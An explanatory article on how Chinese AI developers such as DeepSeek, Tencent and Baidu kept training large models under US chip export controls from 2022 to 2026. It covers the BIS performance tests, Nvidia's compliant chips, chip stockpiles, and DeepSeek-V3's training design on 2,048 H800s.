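# How Chinese AI developers trained frontier models under US chip export controls

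## What training needs from chips, and what the United States restricted

Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has restricted the export to China of the chips that developers use to train large AI models. The restrictions mostly affect chips from Nvidia, the American company whose products dominate AI training. In the first of the rules, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS cited military and human rights grounds. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to design and test weapons, including nuclear weapons, to speed up military decisions, and to monitor its own citizens.

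Chinese developers kept training large models despite the controls. Among the best known are DeepSeek, a start-up whose models startled the industry in January 2025, and the established companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Brookings' commentary *Ball game's over* (June 2026) puts Chinese models months behind the American frontier and attributes the lag to the export controls, which limit compute, the amount of calculation available for training or running a model. A gap of months is small for companies that have had no legal way to import the best chips since 2022. How they managed it depends on which chip capabilities training needs and which of those BIS chose to measure.

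### How much calculation a training run takes

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, arranged in matrices. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text, and the software adjusts the parameters after each batch of predictions. Post-training is later tuning that includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the software adjusts the parameters to make good attempts more likely. Running the finished model for users is called inference.

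All of this is mostly matrix multiplication, so engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications of numbers that can have a fractional part. A simple estimate gives the total for a training run:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses on each token, and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing the token forward through the model takes 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward to find how each parameter contributed to the error takes about 4 more, 2 to carry the error back to the previous layer and 2 to calculate the parameter's correction. The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares tokens with one another. Attention takes more compute as texts get longer, so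 the formula underestimates compute for models that train on very long documents.

A hypothetical model that uses 20 billion parameters per token and trains on 5 trillion tokens needs 6 × 20 billion × 5 trillion, or 6 × 10²³, FLOP. Training it on 1,000 chips would take about a week if each chip ran at a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is close to what Nvidia's H100 reaches in 16-bit arithmetic.

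No training run gets near its chips' peak speed. Chips sit idle while data arrives from memory or other chips, and the formula's total excludes some of the work they do, such as repeating a calculation to save memory. Model FLOPs utilization, or MFU, is the share of peak speed that a run turns into useful model arithmetic. The invented run takes a little over 17 days at an MFU of 40% and 23 days at 30%. Raising MFU from 30% to 40% would let 750 chips do the work of 1,000, so a developer who cannot buy more chips has good reason to work on MFU instead.

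### Four properties of a chip

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for this kind of matrix arithmetic. Its arithmetic speed, the figure in the example above, limits how quickly a given number of chips can finish a training run.

Memory size determines how many chips a model must be spread across. In a common training setup, each parameter needs 16 bytes because the software stores the parameter, its latest correction, a more precise copy and two running averages that steady the updates. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs 1.6 trillion bytes, which would fill twenty chips with 80 gigabytes (GB) each, and processing the training text takes additional memory.

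Memory bandwidth is the speed at which data moves between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units. AI chips get it from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory mounted beside the processor. The interconnect carries data between chips in a server and between servers in a cluster. Chips that share a training run have to add up their corrections to the model at every step, and when a model spans several chips, they also have to exchange intermediate results.

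Pre-training depends most on arithmetic speed and the connections between chips. The software processes thousands of tokens at once, so a chip can use each parameter it fetches from memory on all of them. Memory bandwidth therefore rarely limits the speed of most of the work.

Inference makes different demands on a chip than training does, because the model writes its answer one token at a time and the chip must reread every parameter in use from memory for each new token. For the invented model, at one byte per parameter, that is 20 GB per token. A chip that reads 4,000 GB per second can do this at most 200 times a second. At that rate it does 8 trillion operations per second, less than 1% of what the chip in the example could perform. Operators use the idle arithmetic capacity by serving many users in the same pass, but each user's conversation takes up additional memory.

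Reinforcement learning mixes the two kinds of work because the model must generate attempts before it can be trained on them. A chip with slow arithmetic and fast memory can therefore be decent for much of the work that follows pre-training, even if it is poor for pre-training itself.

### Mixture-of-experts and low precision

Developers can also change the model or how they train it so that they need less of whatever they are short of. Two methods matter most here.

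A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model reduces arithmetic by leaving most of its parameters unused on any one token. In an ordinary model, each layer contains a large block of parameters, the feed-forward network, that processes every token. An MoE layer replaces this block with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router, a small matrix that produces a score for each expert on the current token. The software sends the token only to the few experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighting each by its score. If a layer has 64 experts and sends each token to 4 of them, the token uses one sixteenth of the expert parameters. The parameters used on a given token are called active parameters, and their number, not the model's total, is the N in the compute formula. All 64 experts must still stay in memory, since the next token may go to any of them. They usually sit on different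 chips, so tokens must cross the interconnect to reach their experts, and the outputs must cross it again on the way back. If the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold them fall behind while the rest sit idle.

Low-precision training means doing most of the arithmetic in 8-bit or smaller number formats instead of 16-bit ones. A floating-point format works like scientific notation in binary: one bit gives the sign, some bits give the exponent, which sets the rough size of the number, and the remaining bits give its digits. BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, has 8 bits for the exponent and 7 for the digits, while a widely used 8-bit format has 4 and 3. Halving the length of a number halves the memory it occupies and the amount of data that has to be moved, and it doubles the speed of arithmetic on chips with the right circuits. But 8 bits can represent at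 most 256 values, so small corrections round to zero, large numbers exceed the format's maximum, and the errors can ruin the model over a long run. Engineers limit these errors by multiplying blocks of numbers by a scaling factor that brings them into range, and by keeping steps that are sensitive to error, such as long sums, in 16 or 32 bits.

### The tests of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts chips by performance rather than product name, and an exporter needs a license to send China any chip that meets its performance test. Under the 2022 rule, BIS reviews most such applications with a presumption of denial, so chips that meet the test are effectively banned. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, but BIS also claims authority over certain foreign-made chips whose manufacturers rely on American software, technology or tools, as its *Foreign-Produced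 Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains.

The 2022 test covered chips that reached thresholds for both arithmetic speed and interconnect speed. For arithmetic, the Bureau of Industry and Security multiplied a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation, and set the threshold at 4,800. Multiplying by the bits makes scores comparable across number formats, so 600 trillion 8-bit operations and 300 trillion 16-bit operations both score 4,800. The interconnect threshold was 600 GB per second, counting all of the chip's connections in both directions except those to memory. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and its links to other chips run at 600 GB per second. It narrowly met both thresholds, and the newer H100 met them easily.

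The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a designer could avoid it by making a chip that failed one. Nvidia kept the arithmetic speed of its chips, slowed the links between them to 400 GB per second, and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and the H800. These were the first compliant chips, meaning chips whose makers reduce their performance to meet the export rules in force at the time. Slower links hurt buyers less than slower arithmetic would have, because engineers can rearrange a training run so that less data travels between chips, or so that it travels while the chips are doing other work. They have no comparable way to make up for slower arithmetic.

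A year later BIS more or less conceded this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) acknowledges that some chips outside the 2022 rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In its press release the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it was removing interconnect bandwidth from the test altogether. The new test has two measures:

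- Total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because each step counts as two operations. For the chips discussed here the result is the same as the 2022 score.
- Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters, counting only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors.

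A data center chip now falls under the strict control if its TPP is at least 4,800, regardless of its links, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. BIS also added a milder tier for chips with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Under the 2023 rule, exporters could send these chips to China without a license if they notified BIS first and it did not object within 25 days. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as most gaming graphics cards, stay outside the entry as long as their TPP is below 4,800.

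The Bureau of Industry and Security says the density measure is meant to stop buyers from getting around the controls with a larger number of smaller chips. Suppose a designer splits a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimeters into three chips with a TPP of 1,600 each. Each is far below 4,800, but a buyer can put three in a server instead of one. Because each small chip also has a third of the area, its density is still 6, so the strict control covers it too.

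With Nvidia's published specifications, the two tests come out as follows.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Links between chips (GB/s) | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Barred | Barred |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Allowed | Barred |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | Barred | Barred |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | Allowed | Barred |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Allowed | Allowed |

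Nvidia designed the H20 to pass the 2023 test. Its TPP is just under 2,400 and its density just under 3.2, low enough to avoid even the milder tier. The test did not cover memory and no longer covered interconnect, so Nvidia could give the H20 full-speed links and 96 GB of memory that delivers 4,000 GB per second, more than the H800 had. Chinese buyers got a chip with about 15% of the H800's arithmetic speed but better memory and links, which made it weak for pre-training and good for inference.

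### The rules since 2023

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) itself, because advanced AI models need the capacity and bandwidth it provides. The controls mainly affect Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, which need HBM for their own chips.

The following month, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have placed AI chips under a worldwide licensing system. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, told clients that most of its obligations would not start until May 15, 2025. By then the Trump administration had lost interest in the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May that it would rescind it. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded the rule and confirmed that it was never enforced.

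NVIDIA (2025) reported that the US government told it on April 9, 2025, that it now needed a license to export the H20 to China. An NVIDIA securities filing shows that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of them. This restored interconnect bandwidth to the test, eighteen months after BIS had dropped it. According to Fortune (2025), AMD's competing MI308 fell under the same requirement.

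The United States then loosened its restrictions. According to the legal news service JD Supra, President Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for a 25% fee to the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) implemented this by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The latest rule concerns remote access, the use of chips in a distant data center over a network, and took effect on November 19, 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

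| Date | Change | Official dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A100 and H100 barred | Released October 7, chip entry effective October 21, 2022 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| October 2023 | A800 and H800 barred | Published October 25, effective November 17, 2023 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| December 2024 | HBM under control | Effective December 2, compliance from December 31, 2024 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
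| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced | Published January 15, 2025, formally rescinded November 19, 2026 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| April 2025 | License requirement for the H20 | Notice to Nvidia on April 9, 2025 | NVIDIA |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | H200 allowed case by case | Announced December 8, 2025, effective January 15, 2026 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
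| November 2026 | License requirement for chips in foreign data centers that give Chinese companies significant remote access | Effective November 19, 2026 | Morrison Foerster |

### Four routes to compute

Chinese developers had four ways of getting compute under these rules, and the larger companies combined several of them. They trained on Nvidia chips they had bought before the rules restricted them. They bought compliant chips while these were legal, including hundreds of thousands of H20s, according to Brookings. They also rented Nvidia chips from foreign-owned data centers in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) calls this route a path of least resistance. Under guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), exporters need a license for chips going to a China-based company, even at its sites abroad, and renting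 avoided this requirement. Finally, developers moved part of their work to Chinese chips, mainly Huawei's Ascend line.

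## Chips bought before the rules took effect

US export controls restrict shipments, so a company that already had A100s in a Chinese data center before the ban could keep training on them for as long as they worked. A company's stock depended on how many chips it had bought before each rule took effect, and the US government left a lot of time to buy them.

### The year of the A800

On August 26, 2022, six weeks before BIS published its rule, the US government told Nvidia to stop exporting the A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia disclosed the notice five days later and warned that up to $400 million of quarterly sales was at risk, according to a timeline by the hardware review outlet Gamers Nexus. Chinese buyers had almost no time to stock up on A100s, although TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #ByteDance* reports that shipments of earlier orders continued for a while.

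The A800 gave buyers much more time. Gregory Allen told a House subcommittee in *DeepSeek* (2025) that US officials had expected Chinese customers to have to fall back on the V100, a much slower chip from 2017, while Nvidia spent years designing a new chip that passed the test. But Nvidia could modify finished chips because it builds in redundancy to work around manufacturing defects. It blew fuses on A100s to slow their links and had the A800 on the market by November 2022.

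Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but BIS did not amend the rule until October 2023. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion between the end of October 2022 and the end of October 2023. That figure covers all of the company's sales there, and Allen notes that precise numbers for the A800 and H800 are not available.

The amended rule was supposed to take effect on November 17, 30 days after its announcement, and Nvidia was trying to deliver some orders for 2024 before then, Fortune (2023) reported. Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu had orders for 2024 worth more than $5 billion. But on October 24, Nvidia disclosed that the government had made the restrictions on its chips effective immediately.

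### High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s

The best-documented early stock of chips belongs to High-Flyer, the investment fund that owns DeepSeek. In 2021, it built a cluster called Fire-Flyer 2 with 10,000 A100s, which no US rule restricted at the time. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes the design and its faults in detail.

Nvidia sold the A100 in two forms. One was a module, used in Nvidia's own DGX-A100 server, where fast links called NVLink connect all eight chips. The other, cheaper form was a card that plugs into an ordinary server through PCIe, the standard connection for expansion cards. High-Flyer chose the cards. Its engineers judged them sufficient because many popular models of the time, such as those for image recognition, had fewer than a billion parameters and needed little memory.

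They economized on the network too. Each server has eight A100s and one network adapter, where a DGX-A100 has nine adapters. The roughly 1,250 servers form two zones with only a few links between them, and the scheduling software lets at most one job span both. An and colleagues compare the result with a cluster of DGX-A100 servers, giving prices in relative units:

| | High-Flyer's design | DGX-A100 design |
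|---|---|---|
| Measured 16-bit speed per chip (trillion operations per second) | 220 | 263 |
| Power per server (watts) | 2,500 | 4,200 |
| Network switches | 122 | 1,320 |
| Price of servers | 11,250 | 19,000 |
| Price of network | 350 | 4,000 |
| Total price | 11,600 | 23,000 |

By its own comparison, High-Flyer got about 80% of the performance of a DGX system for half the money, and about a third of the saving came from the network. The DGX network can carry far more data between servers, which mattered little to High-Flyer in 2021 but much more once it began training language models.

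Without NVLink, the cards had to exchange their corrections to the model over PCIe, which is far slower. Nvidia's standard communication software, NCCL, passes the data around all *n* chips in a ring. This takes up (2*n* − 1)/*n* units of PCIe capacity for each unit of data, or almost 2 in a large job. High-Flyer's engineers wrote a replacement, HFReduce, which copies each chip's corrections into the server's main memory, where the CPU adds them up. The servers then combine their sums over the network, and HFReduce copies the result back to the chips. The data crosses PCIe once in each direction, which takes up 1 unit of capacity, and the A100s can keep calculating during the exchange. In tests on 16 to 1,440 chips, HFReduce moved 6.3 to 8.1 GB per second between servers, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 for NCCL.

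When High-Flyer turned to large language models, it added NVLink bridges, small connectors that join the cards in pairs at 600 GB per second. With a bridge, two cards can efficiently share the work of a single layer. The bridges were unreliable and accounted for 5,521 of the 12,970 GPU errors logged on the cluster in one year.

The network's limited bandwidth slowed the training of mixture-of-experts models on large numbers of chips. When the engineers trained a 16-billion-parameter model on 40 chips and then on more, they got 93% of the ideal speedup with 320 chips but only 76% with 640. Their next design has one network adapter for every chip.

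Even so, this was a lot of compute for a start-up to inherit. At an MFU of 30%, 10,000 A100s could perform the earlier example's 6 × 10²³ FLOP in about a week. An and colleagues write that the cluster supports training for DeepSeek's language models, and list models released as late as August 2024. High-Flyer designed the cluster before the export controls existed, so its thrift cannot have been a response to them.

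### The bulk orders of 2023

The large internet companies bought many of their chips while the A800 and H800 were legal. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. They were paying $1 billion, or about $10,000 per chip, according to Inquirer Technology's *China's internet giants order $5 billion of Nvidia chips* (2023). The trade publication Data Center Dynamics adds that the four planned to spend another $4 billion on chips for 2024 and were stockpiling because they feared new restrictions.

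Nvidia responded that internet companies spend billions of dollars a year on data center equipment and often order many months ahead (Qian, 2023, *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*). The response neither confirms nor denies the report, but it is fair, because Chinese companies were racing to build chatbots in 2023 and would have bought many chips even without the threat of a ban. The size of an order therefore does not show how much of it was hoarding.

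The reports are also hard to reconcile. The Chinese publication Jitwei wrote that ByteDance alone had ordered about $1 billion of Nvidia chips in 2023, roughly 100,000 A100s and H800s. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance Has Gobbled Up $1 Billion of Nvidia GPUs* (2023), that equaled the whole Chinese market's orders for 2022. The Financial Times gave the same sum and number of chips for four companies together. The two reports name different chips, so they may describe different orders, but adding them up would risk double counting. The orders for 2024 should not count as stock without evidence of delivery, because the October rule stopped shipments before the year began.

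The companies' statements to investors are stronger evidence, although none of them gave a number of chips. In November 2023 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the company had one of the largest inventories of AI chips in China and had been the first to order H800s. According to BNN Bloomberg, he expected the stock to last for at least a couple more generations of Hunyuan, Tencent's language model. But BusinessLIVE's *Tencent has Nvidia AI chip stockpile but is now looking local* (2023) reports that Lau warned the restrictions would eventually affect Tencent's cloud business, which rents computing to other companies, and said Tencent would have to use its chips more efficiently and look for Chinese ones.

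Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told investors that the company's chip reserve would let it keep improving its Ernie Bot model for one or two years, and that running applications for users required less powerful chips, according to *US chip export rules to have limited impact on Baidu* (Fan, 2023). But Li also said that difficulty in getting the most advanced chips would inevitably affect the pace of AI development in China (TechNode, 2023). Alibaba shelved a plan to spin off its cloud division and blamed uncertainty over the export controls (Fortune, 2023).

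Eighteen months later, Tencent's forecast had not shrunk. In May 2025, Lau said that the company had enough high-end chips for "a few more generations" of training (KrASIA, *Tencent says chip stockpile can power AI training for "generations"*, 2025). This was partly because Tencent was using fewer chips for training. Lau said that the company had recently trained its models on "a smaller cluster" with very good results (Caixin Global, 2025). Tencent may also have added to its stock in the meantime, since the H20 was legal until April 2025. The forecast is also imprecise, because a generation is not a fixed amount of compute, and this makes it a convenient unit for an executive who wants to reassure shareholders. Lau gave applications with immediate returns priority over training, which benefited Tencent's advertising and gaming businesses, among others (Sun, *Tencent Touts Enough GPU Stockpile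 for AI Model Training*, 2025).

### How many chips DeepSeek had in early 2025

DeepSeek's sudden fame in January 2025 started an argument about its hardware. The most cited estimate comes from *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), published by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20, and shared them with High-Flyer. It estimated the total cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion but was "confident" only that spending on chips exceeded $500 million. The article *DeepSeek*, on the German technology news site heise online, gives SemiAnalysis's breakdown by chip type, which adds High-Flyer's A100s for a total of 60,000 chips.

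| Chip | SemiAnalysis estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Documented: An and colleagues describe the cluster |
| H800 | 10,000 | Partly documented: DeepSeek reports using 2,048 to train its V3 model |
| H100 | 10,000 | Anonymous industry sources |
| H20 | 30,000 | Anonymous industry sources; Patel and colleagues mention chips still on order |

Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American data company Scale AI, claimed on CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Heise online suggests that Wang confused the H100 with the Hopper generation as a whole, which seems likely because SemiAnalysis's estimate for all of DeepSeek's Hopper chips is also 50,000. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, so the SemiAnalysis mix would equal roughly 24,500 H100s in raw arithmetic, about half of what Wang claimed.

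Nobody could legally export H100s to China, so if DeepSeek had even 10,000 of them, they would have to have come from smugglers or gray-market dealers. Allen points out that this would give the company a reason to hide them. In its published account, DeepSeek says it trained V3 on H800s, which contradicts the claims that it used H100s for that model.

There is decent evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. The industry analyst Ben Thompson noticed that many of DeepSeek's engineering methods make the most of chips with slow links between them, such as the H800. Allen finds this persuasive but notes that it does not show that DeepSeek owned only H800s. Some Chinese media reported that the company used H100s for R1, the reasoning model that followed V3.

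A letter by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) quotes internal Nvidia records that also give 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours as V3's training time. But DeepSeek had published the same figure, so Nvidia's staff may just have repeated it. The committee also alleges that DeepSeek runs on chips restricted from export to China, but gives no number. The documented minimum is therefore 10,000 A100s and 2,048 H800s. SemiAnalysis may well be right about the rest, but outsiders cannot check this from its published reasoning.

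### How a stockpile ages

High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s have about as much computing power as 3,200 of the newer H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, because an H100 is a little more than three times as fast as an A100. The H100's speed advantage doubles in 8-bit training, because the A100 has no circuits for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic.

Models also need more compute over time. If each new model takes four times as much as the last, a company with a fixed stock of chips that trained one model in a month would need four months for the next and sixteen for the one after. Better methods offset some of this growth. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of four each year. That helps a company with old chips reproduce last year's models, but competitors with newer chips can use better methods too.

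These chips also wear out. High-Flyer's cluster held up well in its first years. In the year that An and colleagues logged, its 10,000 cards had only 57 uncorrectable errors, which take at least a reset or reboot to clear. But by mid-2025, many A100s and H100s in China had been running nonstop for years and were failing at high rates, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. Nvidia is not allowed to repair or replace these chips in China. About a dozen small companies now repair them, two of the companies told Reuters in a story that BNN Bloomberg carried as *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025).

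Companies that bought whatever was legal at the time ended up with a mixture of A100s, H800s and H20s, and training on mixed fleets is inefficient. All chips in a run normally have to finish their share of a step before the next one starts, so the faster chips wait for the slowest. If a developer combines 1,000 H100s with 1,000 A100s and gives each chip the same amount of work, the H100s wait more than two thirds of the time, and the run is slower than on the H100s alone. Engineers can give the faster chips more work, but the chips also differ in memory and in the number formats they support. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* (2026) describes such inefficiencies as well known to Chinese developers, and adds that large uniform clusters become more valuable as models grow.

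The older chips are still expensive. A server with A100s cost about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 and as much as 600,000 yuan by June 2026, according to Digital Citizen's *China's Nvidia Black Market Prices Surge as Chip Smuggling Routes Close* (2026). James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, puts the higher price at $82,000 and links the rise to the crackdown and a customs freeze. Buyers now have fewer alternatives to the A100.

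There seems to be no public count of how many of the early chips still work in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that in late 2025 DeepSeek was still training inside China and had Nvidia chips from before the ban, while Alibaba and ByteDance were moving their training to Southeast Asia. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026) reports that many Chinese developers still used Nvidia chips for their most advanced models in August 2026. They had built their tools around CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and one researcher estimated that switching to Huawei's chips could add at least 50% to the time and cost of a project. The report does not distinguish chips bought before the bans from later purchases or rentals. The A100 prices are indirect evidence that some of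 the oldest stock is still useful, since few buyers would pay 600,000 yuan for a five-year-old server they did not expect to run.

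## DeepSeek-V3: training on 2,048 H800 chips

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, after training it in less than two months on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and it was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Developers rarely describe a training run as fully as this one, though DeepSeek and its competitors have long since moved on to better models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the design, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains how the limits of the H800 influenced it.

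In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat the other open models of the time, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on most benchmarks. It came close to the best closed models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### An H100 with slower links

The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit, and the same 80 GB of memory. Nvidia reduced its 64-bit speed, which The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* puts at 1 trillion operations per second. Scientific simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, but language models hardly use it. Nvidia also cut the speed of NVLink from 900 to 400 GB per second. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Gimps H100 Hopper GPU to Sell as H800 to China* gave 300 GB per second when the chip came out, based on an industry source who had told Reuters that the speed was roughly half the H100's.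 The figure of 400 is more reliable because it comes from Zhao and colleagues, who worked with the chips.

The H800's 400 GB per second counts both directions, so each chip can send 200 GB per second to the others in its server, or about 160 in practice. Traffic between servers travels over InfiniBand, a fast type of data center network, and each chip's adapter sends at most 50 GB per second. H100 servers of the time commonly used the same adapters, so Nvidia's changes slowed only the links inside the server. DeepSeek gave every chip its own adapter to make up for those slower links.

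DeepSeek also saved money on the network. It connected each server's eight network adapters to eight separate networks, a design that can link up to 16,384 chips with only two layers of switches. Zhao and colleagues estimate the cost at $4,390 per connection, compared with $7,500 for a three-layer network. In a test, V3 trained at about 273 billion tokens per day on both this network and a more conventional one. But DeepSeek installed only about an eighth of the chips that the design allows, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to "policy and regulatory constraints."

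The slower NVLink had its most direct effect on how DeepSeek divided the model among the chips. At the 16 bytes per parameter of a common training setup, V3 would fill the memory of 134 chips before processing any text. Many developers split such a model with tensor parallelism, in which several chips share the matrices of each layer. These chips have to exchange partial results within every layer, and Zhao and colleagues judged this inefficient on the H800. DeepSeek avoided it in training and combined three other methods:

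- Pipeline parallelism divides the 61 layers into 16 consecutive stages and gives each stage to a different group of chips.
- Expert parallelism spreads the experts of each layer over 64 chips in 8 servers.
- Data parallelism runs copies of this arrangement side by side on different parts of the text.

To fit the model without tensor parallelism, the engineers had to save memory in other ways. They stored the two running averages for each parameter in 16 bits instead of 32, which saves 4 bytes per parameter, or 2.7 trillion bytes for one copy of the model, as much memory as 34 H800s have. They also discarded some intermediate results that took little computation and recalculated them during the backward pass.

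### Small experts and a shared one

V3's mixture-of-experts design saves arithmetic. In 58 of the 61 layers, the model has 256 experts for the router to choose from and sends each token to 8 of them. A further expert, the shared expert, processes every token. Each expert consists of three matrices of 2,048 by 7,168 numbers. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* uses these dimensions to check the size of the model:

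58 × 256 × 3 × 2,048 × 7,168 ≈ 653 billion

Almost all of V3's parameters are therefore in experts that the router selects from. Each token uses one in 32 of these experts, or about 20 billion parameters. The rest of the 37 billion active parameters are in the shared experts, attention and other parts that every token passes through.

DeepSeek had introduced both features of this design in *DeepSeekMoE* (2024). The first is the use of small experts. If a layer has 16 experts and uses 2 per token, there are 120 possible combinations. Splitting each expert into four and using 8 of the resulting 64 takes the same amount of arithmetic but raises the number of combinations to more than 4.4 billion. With 256 experts, V3 has about 410 trillion combinations in principle. Smaller experts can each specialize in a narrower kind of text. The second feature is a shared expert, meant to learn what all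 texts have in common so that the others do not each have to learn it.

Zhao and colleagues compare the training compute per token with that of two dense models, which use all their parameters on every token:

| Model | Total parameters (billion) | Active parameters (billion) | Training compute per token (billion FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 236 | 21 | 155 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 250 |
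| Qwen 72B | 72 | 72 | 394 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 405 | 2,448 |

V3 uses about a tenth as much compute per token as Llama 3.1 405B. But before post-training, it scored 64.4% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, compared with 52.8% for Llama. Not all of V3's lead is due to its architecture, because the two companies also used different training data.

### Keeping the experts equally busy

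A router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, which then learn faster and get even higher scores. Developers usually prevent this with an auxiliary loss, a penalty that they add to the prediction error:

total loss = prediction error + α × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … )

Here f is each expert's share of the tokens, P is its average score from the router, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The sum grows when the same experts have both high scores and many tokens, so training pushes the router toward an even distribution. But the penalty also pulls the model away from what would predict the text best, so a strong penalty makes the model worse, while a weak one leaves the load uneven.

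DeepSeek mostly replaced the penalty with a method from *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). When the software picks the top eight experts for a token, it adds a separate bias to each expert's score. After each training step, it lowers the bias by 0.001 for experts that received too many tokens and raises it by 0.001 for those that received too few. The software uses the bias only to pick experts and weights their outputs by the original scores when adding them up, so the balancing does not interfere with what the model learns from its errors.

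DeepSeek tested the bias on two smaller models. On the larger one, with 229 billion parameters and 578 billion training tokens, the score on the programming test HumanEval rose from 40.2% to 46.3% and the score on the math test GSM8K from 70.7% to 74.5%, but the score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 68.3% to 67.2%. Another experiment suggests that the gains come from no longer balancing the load within each text, as the usual penalty does, rather than from removing the penalty altogether. When DeepSeek applied a penalty to the whole batch instead, a model with 1 billion parameters reached a loss of 2.253, the same as with the bias, compared with 2.258 for the usual penalty. It seems to help if a text about programming, for example, can use some experts far more than others, as long as the load evens out over the batch.

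V3 kept a very weak penalty (α = 0.0001) to discourage extreme imbalance within a single text. The load stayed even enough that DeepSeek never had to drop tokens, which other developers sometimes do when an expert has too many. Researchers still treat the method as one of the main alternatives to the auxiliary loss, for example in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026).

### Moving tokens while the chips calculate

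Epoch AI estimated how long the traffic between tokens and experts would have taken if DeepSeek had not optimized it. The data for one token is 7,168 numbers at 2 bytes each. Sending it to 8 experts in each of 58 layers, for 14.8 trillion tokens, adds up to about 10²⁰ bytes. Moving all of that over InfiniBand, at 50 GB per second for each of 2,048 chips, would take more than 11 days just for the outward trip in the forward pass. With the return trips and the backward pass, communication alone could easily have taken longer than the 55 days of the actual run.

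DeepSeek reduced this traffic by limiting each token to four servers. Each layer's experts are spread over eight servers, with 32 on each. For every token, the software adds up the two highest expert scores on each server, picks the four servers with the highest sums, and chooses the eight experts from those servers only. The token then crosses InfiniBand at most four times, and NVLink passes it to the right chips within each server. NVLink is 3.2 times as fast as InfiniBand even on the H800, so it can deliver a token to an average of 3.2 experts per server in the time InfiniBand takes to bring in the next one. V3 could therefore have used up to 13 experts per token instead of 8 without slowing communication.

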